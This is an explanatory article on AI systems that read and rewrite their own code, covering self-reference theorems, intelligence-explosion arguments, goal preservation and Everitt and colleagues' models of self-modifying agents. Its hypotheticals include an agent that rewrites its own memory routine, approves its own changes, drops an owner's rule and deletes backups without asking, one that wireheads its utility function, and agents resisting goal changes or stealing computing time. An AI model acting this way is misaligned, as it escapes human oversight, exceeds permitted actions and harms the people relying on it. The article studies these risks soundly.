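# Self-modifying AI: what an agent can change by reading and rewriting its own code

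## What it means for an AI system to read and change its own code

Self-modifying AI is software that can read and change the program it runs on. The term applies to agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue a goal. Self-modification is any change an agent makes to the program, learned numbers or instructions that produce its behaviour.

Self-modifying software is old and mostly harmless. IBM's SSEC computer, demonstrated in January 1948, could change its own instructions, and the Linux operating system still rewrites small parts of its core at start-up to suit the processor. Programmers planned those changes, whereas an AI agent may work out for itself which change to make, and that change may affect how it works out the next one. Much of the argument about such agents is therefore about how much of the next version the agent decides and how much people decide.

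In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software by what the changes achieve. He reserves the term "self-modification" for programs that only alter how their code looks, as a computer virus does to escape detection. Self-improving programs raise their own performance, for instance by tuning their settings against a fixed measure of success. In recursive self-improvement, each gain must also increase the program's ability to make further gains. On Yampolskiy's account, a system that adds more memory of the kind it already has does not meet this condition, because it would have to engineer a faster kind.

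### How a program can contain its own description

It is not obvious that a program can hold a complete description of itself. The natural attempt fails, as Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Toronto, points out. A program that prints a fixed text must contain that text and also the instruction to print it, so what it prints is never the whole program. The way out is to use one piece of text twice. This line of Python does so:

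`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The part in quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with a gap (the `%r`) where the quotation belongs. The final instruction fills the gap with the template, adds the quotation marks and prints the result, which matches the original line character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied self-reference.

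A quine can only print itself, but in 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem. For any computable task that has the text of a program as one of its inputs, some program carries out that task using its own text as that input. Programmers can therefore write as if their language had an instruction that fetches the program's own code, and a mechanical translation turns every such program into one that doesn't need the instruction. Hadzilacos gives the example of a program that computes factorials (such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). It fetches its own code, runs that code on the next number down and multiplies the result by the number it started with.

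An agent on an ordinary computer needs no such ingenuity, since it can open the file that holds its code. The theorem matters because it shows that logic does not prevent a program from accessing its own text. Logic does limit what a program can work out from that text about its behaviour. Under Rice's theorem, from 1953, no general procedure can decide from code alone whether a program's behaviour has a given property, such as returning zero for every input, unless all programs have that property or none do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives a full proof, and self-access allows a short one. Suppose a perfect checker for "always returns zero" existed. Someone could then write a program that fetches its own code, runs the checker on it, and returns one if the checker's verdict is yes and zero if it is no. Either verdict would be wrong, so no such checker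 exists.

The result concerns a procedure that must work for every program, so an engineer or an agent may still be able to establish what one particular routine does. But it does mean that an agent can have access to its own files without having self-transparency, which is an understanding of how its own workings produce its behaviour.

### What counts as an agent's own code

In a present-day AI system, "own source code" covers several layers, which differ greatly in size and in how changes to them take effect. The scaffold is the ordinary code and prompts around a model that give it tools, memory and a working procedure. Its prompts are standing instructions in everyday language, and the agent often also keeps notes from earlier tasks. An agent with permission to edit these can change its later behaviour by adding a sentence. The model itself is a neural network whose weights, the numbers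 it acquired in training, encode most of its knowledge and behaviour. The training code and training data form a further layer, which produced the weights but is not used when the finished model runs.

The proportions are easy to see in an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model in April 2026 with four programs for running it, totaling 1,686 lines, or about 34 pages at fifty lines per page. The longest program (827 lines) defines the network. The others supply low-level routines for the calculation (536), convert the weights to a usable format (168) and generate text (155). The total excludes the general-purpose software libraries the programs rely on.

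DeepSeek's repository also contains 64 files of weights, most of them 13.9 gigabytes each. The model has 1.6 trillion weights in total and uses 49 billion of them for each token, or word fragment, that it processes (DeepSeek, 2026). There are about 950 million weights for every line of code. The weights take up roughly ten million times as much space as the folder of programs, which is 76.3 kilobytes.

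An agent that read those 34 pages would learn how the model's arithmetic works, but very little about what the model knows or how it tends to act. Training put that into the weights, which nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads code. The release does not include the training code, and DeepSeek describes the data only in general terms, as more than 32 trillion tokens of public material from the internet, licensed collections, and question-and-answer pairs that its research team produced. With access to every published file, an agent running on V4-Pro could edit the programs or overwrite the weights, but it could not repeat the training that produced the weights.

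### Learning, editing in place and building a successor

Neural networks change a great deal without modifying themselves in the sense used here. In ordinary learning, engineers choose a procedure that adjusts the weights in response to data, and the model does not control this process. According to Yampolskiy's summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of arrangement non-recursive optimization, because one component of the system optimizes another.

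An agent edits itself in place when it changes the files it runs on, such as its prompt, search routine or weights, and then keeps running with those changes. It can also write or train a separate system to take over its work. Editing in place destroys the old version unless someone kept a copy, while a separate system can run alongside the original agent so the two can be compared.

As far as goals are concerned, an agent that rewrites its own code is doing much the same thing as one that builds a new agent. Yampolskiy observes that after enough rewrites most of an agent's original code will be gone, which makes it unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He suggests regarding the agent instead as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. According to an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate on AI risk took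 place, an agent that pursues outcomes and understands that its code affects them will have aims for that code. If it cannot edit itself, it might build a new agent with the code it would have preferred. Locking an agent out of its own files therefore does not settle which goals will be pursued later. In both cases different code will later act in the old agent's place, and the old agent's goals will matter only to the extent that the new code preserves them. "Successor" therefore refers here to any version that runs after a change, whether edited or newly built.

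### Four decisions in the improvement loop

Successors come out of an improvement loop, in which a change is proposed and tested, and a version is selected and put into operation. The agent may make any of these four decisions, and so may an engineer, a company's release team or another program. "Influence from within" means the number of these decisions the agent makes, which is zero in ordinary learning.

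Yampolskiy makes a coarser distinction between direct recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications itself, and indirect self-improvement, in which human scientists and AI share the work. The indirect kind covers many arrangements, from an agent that suggests an occasional edit to one that does everything except give final approval. Counting the decisions the agent makes is a way to distinguish them.

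A validation gate is a test that a changed version must pass before it may run, and whoever designs the gate decides what counts as better. This may be uncontroversial for a program with one narrow job, but Yampolskiy notes that in general-purpose software a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to say that the new version is an improvement.

Suppose an agent looks after a small firm's computers. It keeps notes on past tasks, and a short memory-search routine fetches the five notes whose wording is closest to each new request. The agent finds that the routine often misses useful notes, so it drafts a replacement that favours notes from tasks it finished quickly.

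Suppose first that the agent makes all four decisions. It tries the new routine on forty old tasks, scores the results by speed, finds an improvement, keeps the new version and restarts itself. Its notes include an instruction from the firm's owner to ask before deleting any backup. Tasks that involved this note were slow because the agent had to wait for a reply, so the new routine ranks the note low and soon stops fetching it. The agent then begins to delete backups without asking, though neither it nor anyone at the firm intended to drop the rule. It will also design the next round's test without retrieving the rule.

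If the agent can only propose changes, it submits the same draft to an engineer. The engineer runs the routine on tasks the agent has not seen, including one that calls for the backup rule, and the routine fails there. The engineer then chooses a version that always fetches standing instructions, installs it and keeps the old one in reserve. The agent has still shaped the result, since it picked the routine to work on and wrote the draft that the engineer read. Its influence could also grow without any change to the firm's rules. If the engineer is busy and accepts the agent's own test results, the agent again controls the testing.

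### Goals, drift and oversight

The loss of the backup rule is a small case of value drift, in which an agent's goals or standards change over successive versions without anyone choosing the change. The engineer provided oversight, which is the ability of people outside the agent to understand, approve, reverse or stop its changes. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a firm that keeps copies of old versions can reverse a change that no one there understands, provided somebody notices the problem.

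Theorists who want to reason precisely about an agent's goals usually describe them with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the firm's agent assigns 10 to a quick repair with the backups intact, 6 to a repair that comes a day late because it waited for permission, and 0 to a quick repair that loses the backups. If going ahead at once has an even chance of losing the backups, that option is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than 6, so the agent waits. If the 0 were a 4, the same option would be worth 7, and this one change would make the agent go ahead. Models such as V4-Pro contain no such list of numbers for an engineer to look up,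 so people have to infer their goals largely from their behavior.

### Five views and four disputed points

There are five main views on self-modifying agents. One is that an AI that understood its own workings would improve itself rapidly, as Yudkowsky expected of "seed AI". Another is that a rational agent will protect its present goals when it rewrites itself, because a successor with different goals would serve the present ones badly. Some researchers think an agent should prove each rewrite safe before making it. Others argue that an agent has reason not to improve itself, because it may be unable to ensure that a more capable successor would share its goals. Sceptics argue that access to source code changes little, because only a small part of a current system's abilities lies in its code.

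The five views disagree about how much current systems can read and change in themselves, whether goals and safety rules survive repeated rewriting, whether gains from self-modification lead to further gains or run out, and whether outside oversight can keep up with the changes.

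## The view that self-understanding leads to rapid self-improvement

The argument that a machine able to redesign itself would soon surpass people goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He expected it to be abrupt because he thought no mechanical brain would be of much use until it neared a critical size, so there would be only a short interval between having no very good machines and having a great many.

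Good's essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) contains the version of this view closest to self-modification. Good imagined building a machine with the native ability of the infant Newton, educating it, teaching it "its own construction" and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. In case a selfish machine refused to design its own replacement, Good proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

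The best-known statement of this view is in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often omit.

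In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Good assumed the design step can repeat. Good's definition makes the machine a better designer than any person, but it leaves open whether each successor will improve enough to produce another gain of the same size. Good thought it fairly probable that a machine of ordinary human ability, if anyone could build one, would become ultraintelligent at double the cost. He gave no evidence for that figure, and his predicted dates were too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought the twentieth century more likely than not.

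### What access to its own code would give a mind

Good said little about why a machine should be especially skilled at redesigning itself. Yudkowsky gave reasons in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), where he described "seed AI", an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky first argued that evolution designs poorly because it keeps small changes that help at once but can hardly ever make two changes that help together and do harm separately. The genetic code, for example, uses 64 three-letter codons for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution cannot reassign a spare codon to a new amino acid, because the change would wreck almost everything already written in the code unless millions of other changes came with it. Programmers routinely make such coordinated changes. Yudkowsky therefore expected the human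 brain to be full of small refinements but to lack many larger improvements in design.

Yudkowsky suggested that a mind with access to its own code might be able to improve itself, and he listed several advantages it would have. One is a built-in sense for the structure of programs. People have large brain areas devoted to sight and none devoted to code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who places one pixel at a time. An AI with this sense might perceive a fault in a routine as directly as a person sees a dent in a car. It could then outdo people at programming well before it matched their general intelligence.

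Another advantage is low-level introspection. People can think about their thoughts, but they cannot observe a memory forming, deliberately adjust how they learn a skill, or edit a neuron. An AI could record and change such processes. It could also remove what Yudkowsky called misoptimisations, traits that helped our ancestors but now work against us. He suggested that people who could edit their own source code would enjoy lettuce as much as chocolate and reduce their boredom when doing their taxes.

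The remaining advantages come from hardware. By the estimates Yudkowsky used, five million years of evolution from *Australopithecus* to modern humans increased the capacity of the front of the brain sixfold relative to other primates. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in 3.9 years, and a project with an impressive result might raise enough money to give its AI hundreds of times more hardware at once. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a 2002 chip could carry out billions of sequential steps in that time. Yudkowsky applied this speed advantage mainly to simple, routine thinking, because the brain has some hundred trillion connections working in parallel and a computer would have to use much of its speed to imitate them.

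Not all of these advantages depend on self-understanding. More hardware and faster steps can help any program, even one that has never read its own code. The advantages that would let an AI redesign itself are the sense for code and the introspection, and both were proposals for things that programmers would have to build. Yudkowsky cautioned that a real AI might not share the strengths of ordinary software, because its intelligence would lie many layers above its code. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has since objected that AI systems learned to program in much the same style as people do, without the new sense Yudkowsky described.

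### Weak and strong self-improvement

Human culture already improves itself in one respect, since knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge. To explain why an AI might differ, Yudkowsky separated the improver from the content it works on. In *weak* self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant while the content grows and its parts reinforce one another. Scientists today have far more knowledge and better instruments than people had fifty thousand years ago, but much the same brains. Evolution also fits this description, because mutation and selection stayed much the same as animals became more intelligent.

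In *strong* self-improvement, the changes an agent makes also make it better at improving itself. If an agent maintains a firm's computers, collecting more notes on past repairs is weak self-improvement. Rewriting its fault-finding routine is strong self-improvement, provided that it also uses the routine to find faults in itself. Good sketched a similar distinction in his 1958 lecture. He defined learning as modifying a procedure in the light of experience, and added that a learner might also modify how it makes such modifications, and so on.

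Yudkowsky described how the loop would begin. Once an AI has improved one of its components, it is partly the cause of that component, so any later gain in its ability, whether from a programmer or from the AI itself, gives it a chance to improve the component again. If the AI has reworked only a few small parts of itself, these second rounds will add little compared with what the programmers do. If it has reworked most of itself, one gain may set off many others. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, where the size of the first domino matters much less than how the rest are arranged.

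He cautiously concluded that the record of human progress sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how fast an AI could improve itself. Human culture has grown roughly exponentially, but the intelligence improving it was already capable and stayed constant. An AI would start with a weak ability to improve itself, and that ability would grow, so its progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

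### From programmer-led to AI-led development

The 2002 paper describes the stages an AI might pass through on separate scales, three of which concern its work on itself. The first row compares the AI to an optimising compiler, which translates code into machine instructions and makes it run faster without changing what it does.

| Stage | What the AI understands of its code | Where further improvements come from | Who drives development |
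|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It can rewrite code without changing the underlying method, as a compiler does | A fixed set of routines, soon used up | Programmers, for whom the AI is no more help than a compiler |
| 2 | It grasps simple purposes, and so can replace one way of storing a list with another | Searches in which each further gain costs far more computing | Programmers, with small improvements by the AI to a few components |
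| 3 | It can connect a measure of usefulness to a particular method, and so invent and test new methods | Many possible improvements in view, though only programmers can open up new kinds | Programmers supply nearly all the creativity, while the AI may do much of the work |
| 4 | It can trace how its code produces its intelligence, and add a new process that contributes to it | Some of the AI's own changes make it clever enough to see new kinds of improvement | Both make improvements of the same kind, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

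An AI may be at different stages on different scales. Yudkowsky also pointed out that his list stops early because researchers at the time treated the later stages as taboo. In those stages, the AI would match the programmers and then overtake them. At some point its progress would become open-ended, meaning that each set of improvements would make it capable enough to find the next without human help.

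The last column shows who thinks of the improvements, not who tests them, chooses between versions or puts one into operation. An AI could reach the fourth stage while people still did all three. Yudkowsky expected programmers to supply the measures of success in the early stages, because a weak AI could improve only small parts of itself, and only against simple, clear-cut targets. He did not say whether or when programmers would stop supplying them.

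Yudkowsky insisted that recursive self-improvement cannot start from nothing. An AI with little intelligence would understand little of any complicated system, including its own design, and would stay at the level of a compiler. He argued that programmers must first build a system with some general intelligence, and most of the paper is about that task. Recursive self-improvement would be a consequence of succeeding at it, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He allowed one exception in theory, because evolution had produced general intelligence without having any, though it took a very long time.

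He saw no reason for an AI to stop improving once it reached human level. Humans are the first species on Earth clever enough to study intelligence, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if their level were also the limit for all possible minds on any hardware. This is a good argument against a ceiling at human level, but it does not show how quickly an AI would pass that level, which depends on how hard each further improvement is to find.

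### The claim that such a process stalls or explodes

Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008. He argued that a process good at developing other processes, when turned on itself, should either halt or take off, and is extremely unlikely to advance at anything like the pace of human progress. His follow-up the next day, *Hard Takeoff*, defined a fast rise as one that takes weeks or hours. LessWrong's entry on recursive self-improvement lists the main reasons to expect a sudden jump: one improvement can lead to another, an AI may find spare computing power it can use at once, and a hard problem may be followed by a run of very easy ones.

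*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a later paper by Yudkowsky, illustrates the reasoning with a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron released. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

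Suppose each unit of improvement makes *k* units of further improvement possible. If *k* is 0.9, a first gain of one unit leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the total never exceeds ten units. If *k* is 1.1, each round is larger than the last, and the total exceeds 1,100 units after fifty rounds. Steady progress would require *k* to stay almost exactly at one, and there seems to be no reason to expect that.

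A commenter on the 2008 post called this the most important and controversial claim in the argument, and said it was convincing only if nothing in the process worked against growth. The commenter also thought that research in a single field brings diminishing returns. Chip makers, for instance, have had to invest exponentially more to maintain their rate of progress, and an AI that kept studying how to improve itself might face the same problem.

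The objection is logically sound, because *k* need not stay fixed. Suppose an agent works faster in proportion to its ability and starts by gaining one point of ability a month. If the work needed for each further point rises in proportion to ability, an agent twice as able works twice as fast but has twice as much work to do, so it keeps gaining one point a month. If the work instead rises with the square of ability, an agent that starts at 1 reaches 3 after four months, 5 after twelve and 7 after twenty-four, and its progress keeps slowing. In both cases the process is recursive, because each gain helps with the next, but growth neither stops nor accelerates. Growth accelerates only if the work needed for each point rises more slowly than the agent's ability.

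Yudkowsky answered by asking for a plausible example, other than diminishing returns, of something that would counteract the AI's self-improvement. He thought the historical evidence nearly ruled out diminishing returns strong enough to do so. He said that bureaucracy slows human economies because of people's stupidity and conflicting interests, and that an AI would have neither problem. If something did hold the AI back, the AI would have every reason to remove it. The reader replied that organisations and other systems tend to grow until they are as complicated as they can manage, so a cleverer system would run into harder problems of its own. Another commenter raised absolute limits, such as the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information without error. Yudkowsky accepted that limits exist, but said that a limit far above the human level would not make the sceptics right.

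Yudkowsky's historical evidence comes mainly from human evolution. In the 2013 paper, he observes that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Better minds apparently did not become drastically harder to produce, even though evolution itself never became any cleverer. An AI that could also reinvest its gains in its own design ought to do better. The evidence is relevant but thin. Yudkowsky calls this summary incredibly oversimplified, the evidence concerns only one line of descent, and what is hard for evolution may differ from what is hard for an engineer. The reader who challenged the 2008 claim also pointed out a selection effect in the same thread, which is that a species can ask the question only if its own intelligence happened to rise far enough.

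By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the matter as an open problem, and he described three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", the returns on thinking are so poor that a million units of work bring a gain of about six, and reinvesting those six raises the gain only to 6.000003. In the "intelligence combustion", a position he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy and no single system matters much. Growth in this case is steady and gives people some chance to react, which Yudkowsky's 2008 post had treated as barely possible. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI gains quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky still favoured the explosion, but he wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI.

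A narrower part of the 2008 claim still holds despite the objection. An AI need not work at the pace of human researchers, and the agent that gains one point a month could gain one an hour on faster hardware. Its overseers might then have as little time to respond as in an intelligence explosion, even though its growth never accelerated.

### How its supporters have revised the view

The idea of seed AI dates from a time when little in AI worked well. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, recall that it was reasonable in 2003 to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that they could then write a small, clean program that would take over the work of improving itself. Instead, deep learning, the training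 of large neural networks on data, produced capable systems that nobody understands well. Soares and Bensinger accept that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go.

Soares and Bensinger argue that the main conclusion was that a sufficiently capable AI would rapidly improve until it far surpassed humans, not that people should expect seed AI. They say self-improvement was a conservative way to argue for this against people who thought machines could not get much beyond the human level. Soares and Bensinger now think that people may stumble into building an AI with dangerous abilities before it has done much to improve itself. A messy mind might master some powerful technology before it could make sense of its own workings. In the discussion that followed, Soares added that self-improvement is easier to start in a clean mind than in a huge opaque model, though he still expected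 some self-modification to play a part.

A commenter objected that this account plays down the original plan, because MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had intended to build a seed AI itself. The 2002 paper supports this objection, since Yudkowsky wrote there that he was pursuing general intelligence as a means to seed AI, and seed AI as a means to an AI beyond the human level. Soares and Bensinger grant that seed AI was Yudkowsky's leading guess before deep learning, so the dispute is partly about emphasis.

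Soares and Bensinger also cite AlphaZero as support for their view. This DeepMind program taught itself board games by playing against itself, and it far surpassed human players. It is good evidence that an AI can pass the human level quickly in at least one field. But its designers wrote the training procedure, and the program did not change it. In the terms of the 2002 paper, AlphaZero improved weakly. Its success shows that rapid gains do not require strong self-improvement, but it is little evidence of what strong self-improvement would add.

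The revised view therefore now treats self-understanding as only one of several possible sources of rapid progress. Yudkowsky and Soares return to it in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that present AIs understand their weights no better than people understand their own neurons, and so cannot remake themselves at will. They add that a later AI might become smart enough to understand and edit its weights, or might work out how to build a different kind of AI that is comprehensible enough to understand itself.

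An AI that built such a successor would need skill at AI research but would not need to understand its own weights. The successor would be the first self-transparent system. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI able to correct its flaws would decide for itself what counts as a flaw, so the goals it already has at that point matter a great deal.

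## The view that a rational agent will protect its goals when it rewrites itself

An AI that can rewrite its own code can also change the goals its makers gave it, but Yudkowsky (2008) argued in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that it could have this ability without having a motive to use it. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that other people stay alive. He might be delighted with the result after taking the pill, but that is no reason to take it, because when he has to decide he does not yet enjoy murder.

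### Judging new goals by present ones

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals in this way, whatever the goals were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the same tendency "goal-content integrity". The argument has three premises:

1. An agent chooses the action that it expects to serve its present goals best.
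2. Its later goals will guide its later actions, and it can foresee this.
3. A later version with different goals will usually do less for the present goals than a version that shares them.

It follows that the agent will usually reject a change to its goals, and will take some trouble to prevent one.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that the argument lets someone predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goals, the things it values for their own sake, as long as the agent is at least minimally competent at choosing means to its ends. Bostrom restricted the argument to final goals because agents routinely drop subgoals as they learn more. The agent that looks after a small firm's computers might plan to replace a disk, then abandon the plan after testing the disk and finding it sound, without any change to its final goal.

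In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about his paper, Omohundro described an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a random fault or an arsonist's suggestion. By the agent's original standard, this is worse than being switched off, because it would then destroy books as well as stop protecting them.

Omohundro thought such an agent would edit itself often, because a faster algorithm would improve everything it did afterward, but carefully, because a mistake that changed its goals would do lasting harm. He therefore expected it to study its own workings in detail before changing them. He also expected it to write its goals down explicitly, so that later versions would know what to preserve when they edited themselves. Omohundro's agent seeks self-transparency partly to protect its goals, whereas Yudkowsky had valued self-transparency mainly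 as a source of ability.

An agent locked out of its own files might still build a successor. Omohundro thought that making an agent averse to editing its own code would fail for the same reason, and also because the agent could put a layer of software on top of that code and edit the layer instead.

Bostrom thought that, at least for software, preserving goals is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, as long as another copy with the same goals keeps running. Such an agent might accept being replaced by a very different program that shared its goals, but resist a small edit that changed only those goals.

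### When an agent would change its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed exceptions, and the most interesting concern bargaining. Suppose a rival could steal something worth 10 to an agent, and the agent would lose a further 3 by punishing the rival afterwards. An agent with its original goals would not punish the rival, because that would only add to its loss, and a rival who knows this will steal. But if the agent rewrites its utility function to value retribution, and the rival can see that it has done so, the threat of punishment becomes believable and may prevent the theft.

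Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher. Bostrom gave a friendlier version, in which an agent adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets others verify the change so that they will trust it in a deal. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a similar example, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts.

An agent may also change its goals because other people or agents care what they are, either to please them or to frustrate them. An agent can also have goals about its own goals. Bostrom mentioned an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. Omohundro imagined a utility function that measures how long the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero, which the agent can satisfy only by overwriting the stored function. An agent might also delete part of its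 utility function to save memory if it hardly ever expects to use that part.

In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goals. They are exceptions to the third premise, because a version with different goals would serve the present ones better. The argument therefore supports the claim that an agent will change its goals only when its present goals favour the change. How often that happens depends on the agent's surroundings. Omohundro thought the storage and self-reference cases were unlikely to matter much, but agents that could inspect one another's code might often have reason to adjust their goals to reach a bargain.

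People seem to guard their goals less closely than the argument predicts. Bostrom observed that someone who does not particularly like children may still decide to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. He suggested that people often do not know exactly what their final goals are, so an apparent change of goal may be a discovery about an old one. Some may also want to become someone who cares about another person, and others may want to remove inconsistencies among their goals. These explanations preserve the argument but make it hard to test on people, because almost any change of goal could serve an unstated earlier goal.

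### Three ways of valuing the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when the argument holds. At each step the agent chooses an action on the world together with its utility function for the next step, then receives an observation. In a variant, it directly chooses its next policy, which is a complete rule for selecting actions. The agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but an agent that stays safe in the model should also stay safe with fewer opportunities to modify itself.

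A utility function in the model gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, multiplying each by a further factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for every step of delay, so that near results count for more than distant ones. Call the agent's present utility function u₁, the functions it will have at later steps u₂, u₃ and so on, and the record of actions and observations after each step h₁, h₂ and so on. E stands for an average weighted by probability. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three agents by how they value the future:

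- A *hedonistic* agent scores each step by the utility function it will have adopted by then: E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …].
- An *ignorant* agent scores every step by its present function, E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …], and predicts the future as if its present policy will choose every action.
- A *realistic* agent uses the same sum as the ignorant agent, but predicts that whichever policy it installs will choose the later actions.

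Suppose an agent is about to play ten games of chess. Its utility function assigns 1 to a win and 0 to any other result, and the agent expects to win six games. It then finds a bug in the text interface it uses to enter moves. By typing a command, it can replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every game, whatever the result. Assume that an agent with the new function would play carelessly and lose every game, and ignore γ to keep the arithmetic simple.

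| Agent | Its estimate if it keeps its utility function | Its estimate if it rewrites the function | What it does | Games it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites | 0 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either, since it sees no difference | 6 or 0 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps its function | 6 |

The hedonistic agent counts the ten points that the new function will award. Foreseeing all ten defeats would not stop it, because it would still give each one a score of 1. The ignorant agent judges by wins but assumes it will keep playing as well as before, so the command appears to make no difference. The realistic agent also judges by wins, and it foresees that a version with nothing to gain from winning will lose.

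### What Everitt and colleagues proved

Everitt and colleagues proved that it is always optimal for the hedonistic agent to adopt a utility function that awards 1 in every situation, if such a function is available to it. Doing so yields a total value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest the model permits (10 if γ is 0.9). The agent would have no incentive to rewrite itself only if it could already reach that total without doing so.

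The theorem on the ignorant agent assumes that utilities, beliefs and the available policies depend only on what happens in the world, not on the record of past modifications. The agent therefore assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a modification, so it may modify itself by accident, for instance by damaging its circuits while doing something else. Designers are likely to produce such an agent if they treat it as separate from the world it acts on, as in standard models of learning.

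The theorem on the realistic agent makes the same assumption about beliefs and utilities, and adds that the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic rule. Every policy the agent later installs will then choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the original policy would have chosen. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent installed a policy that would act worse after some observation. The model gives every observation some chance of occurring, so installing this policy would yield a lower expected total utility than keeping the present one. An optimal agent would therefore not have installed it. The same reasoning applies to every later version.

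Under the theorem, the agent can still change its code, for instance to run faster, as long as its behaviour remains equally good by the original standard. The theorem also covers every optimal policy. In 2012 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had shown only that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself, so other optimal policies might still have included harmful self-modifications. The guarantee applies only to situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy might behave badly in a situation that should never arise.

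The theorem's assumptions rule out the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allowed, so it does not conflict with them. In the model, the world cannot react to the agent's modifications, so the agent cannot deter a rival by giving itself a desire for retribution. Utility cannot depend on the agent's own goals, and storing a utility function uses no resources. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and calculates perfectly. An agent that misjudges the effects of a rewrite could lose its goals while trying to keep them.

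Everitt and colleagues describe it as nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well by its original utility function, since the realistic rule is to maximise that function. The more informative finding is how easily an agent can fail to be realistic. To preserve its goals, an agent must both foresee the effects of a modification and judge them by its present goals, and designers could leave out either requirement.

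### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent must protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has. It can do everything the goal requires until it gives the goal up, and after that it no longer has the goal.

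In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, but she does not press it. The critic held that she acts irrationally when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues reply that no failure occurs while she has the goal, because the wall goes unpainted only after she has stopped caring about it. In the same discussion, Southan granted that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational, but the paper claims only that giving the goal up is not irrational.

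The critic has the stronger argument about Marian if wanting a blue wall means wanting it to be blue on the second day, whatever she wants by then. But that is an assumption about how she values the future, and rationality alone doesn't require it. The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents can all follow their own rules perfectly, but only the realistic one has a reason to press the button.

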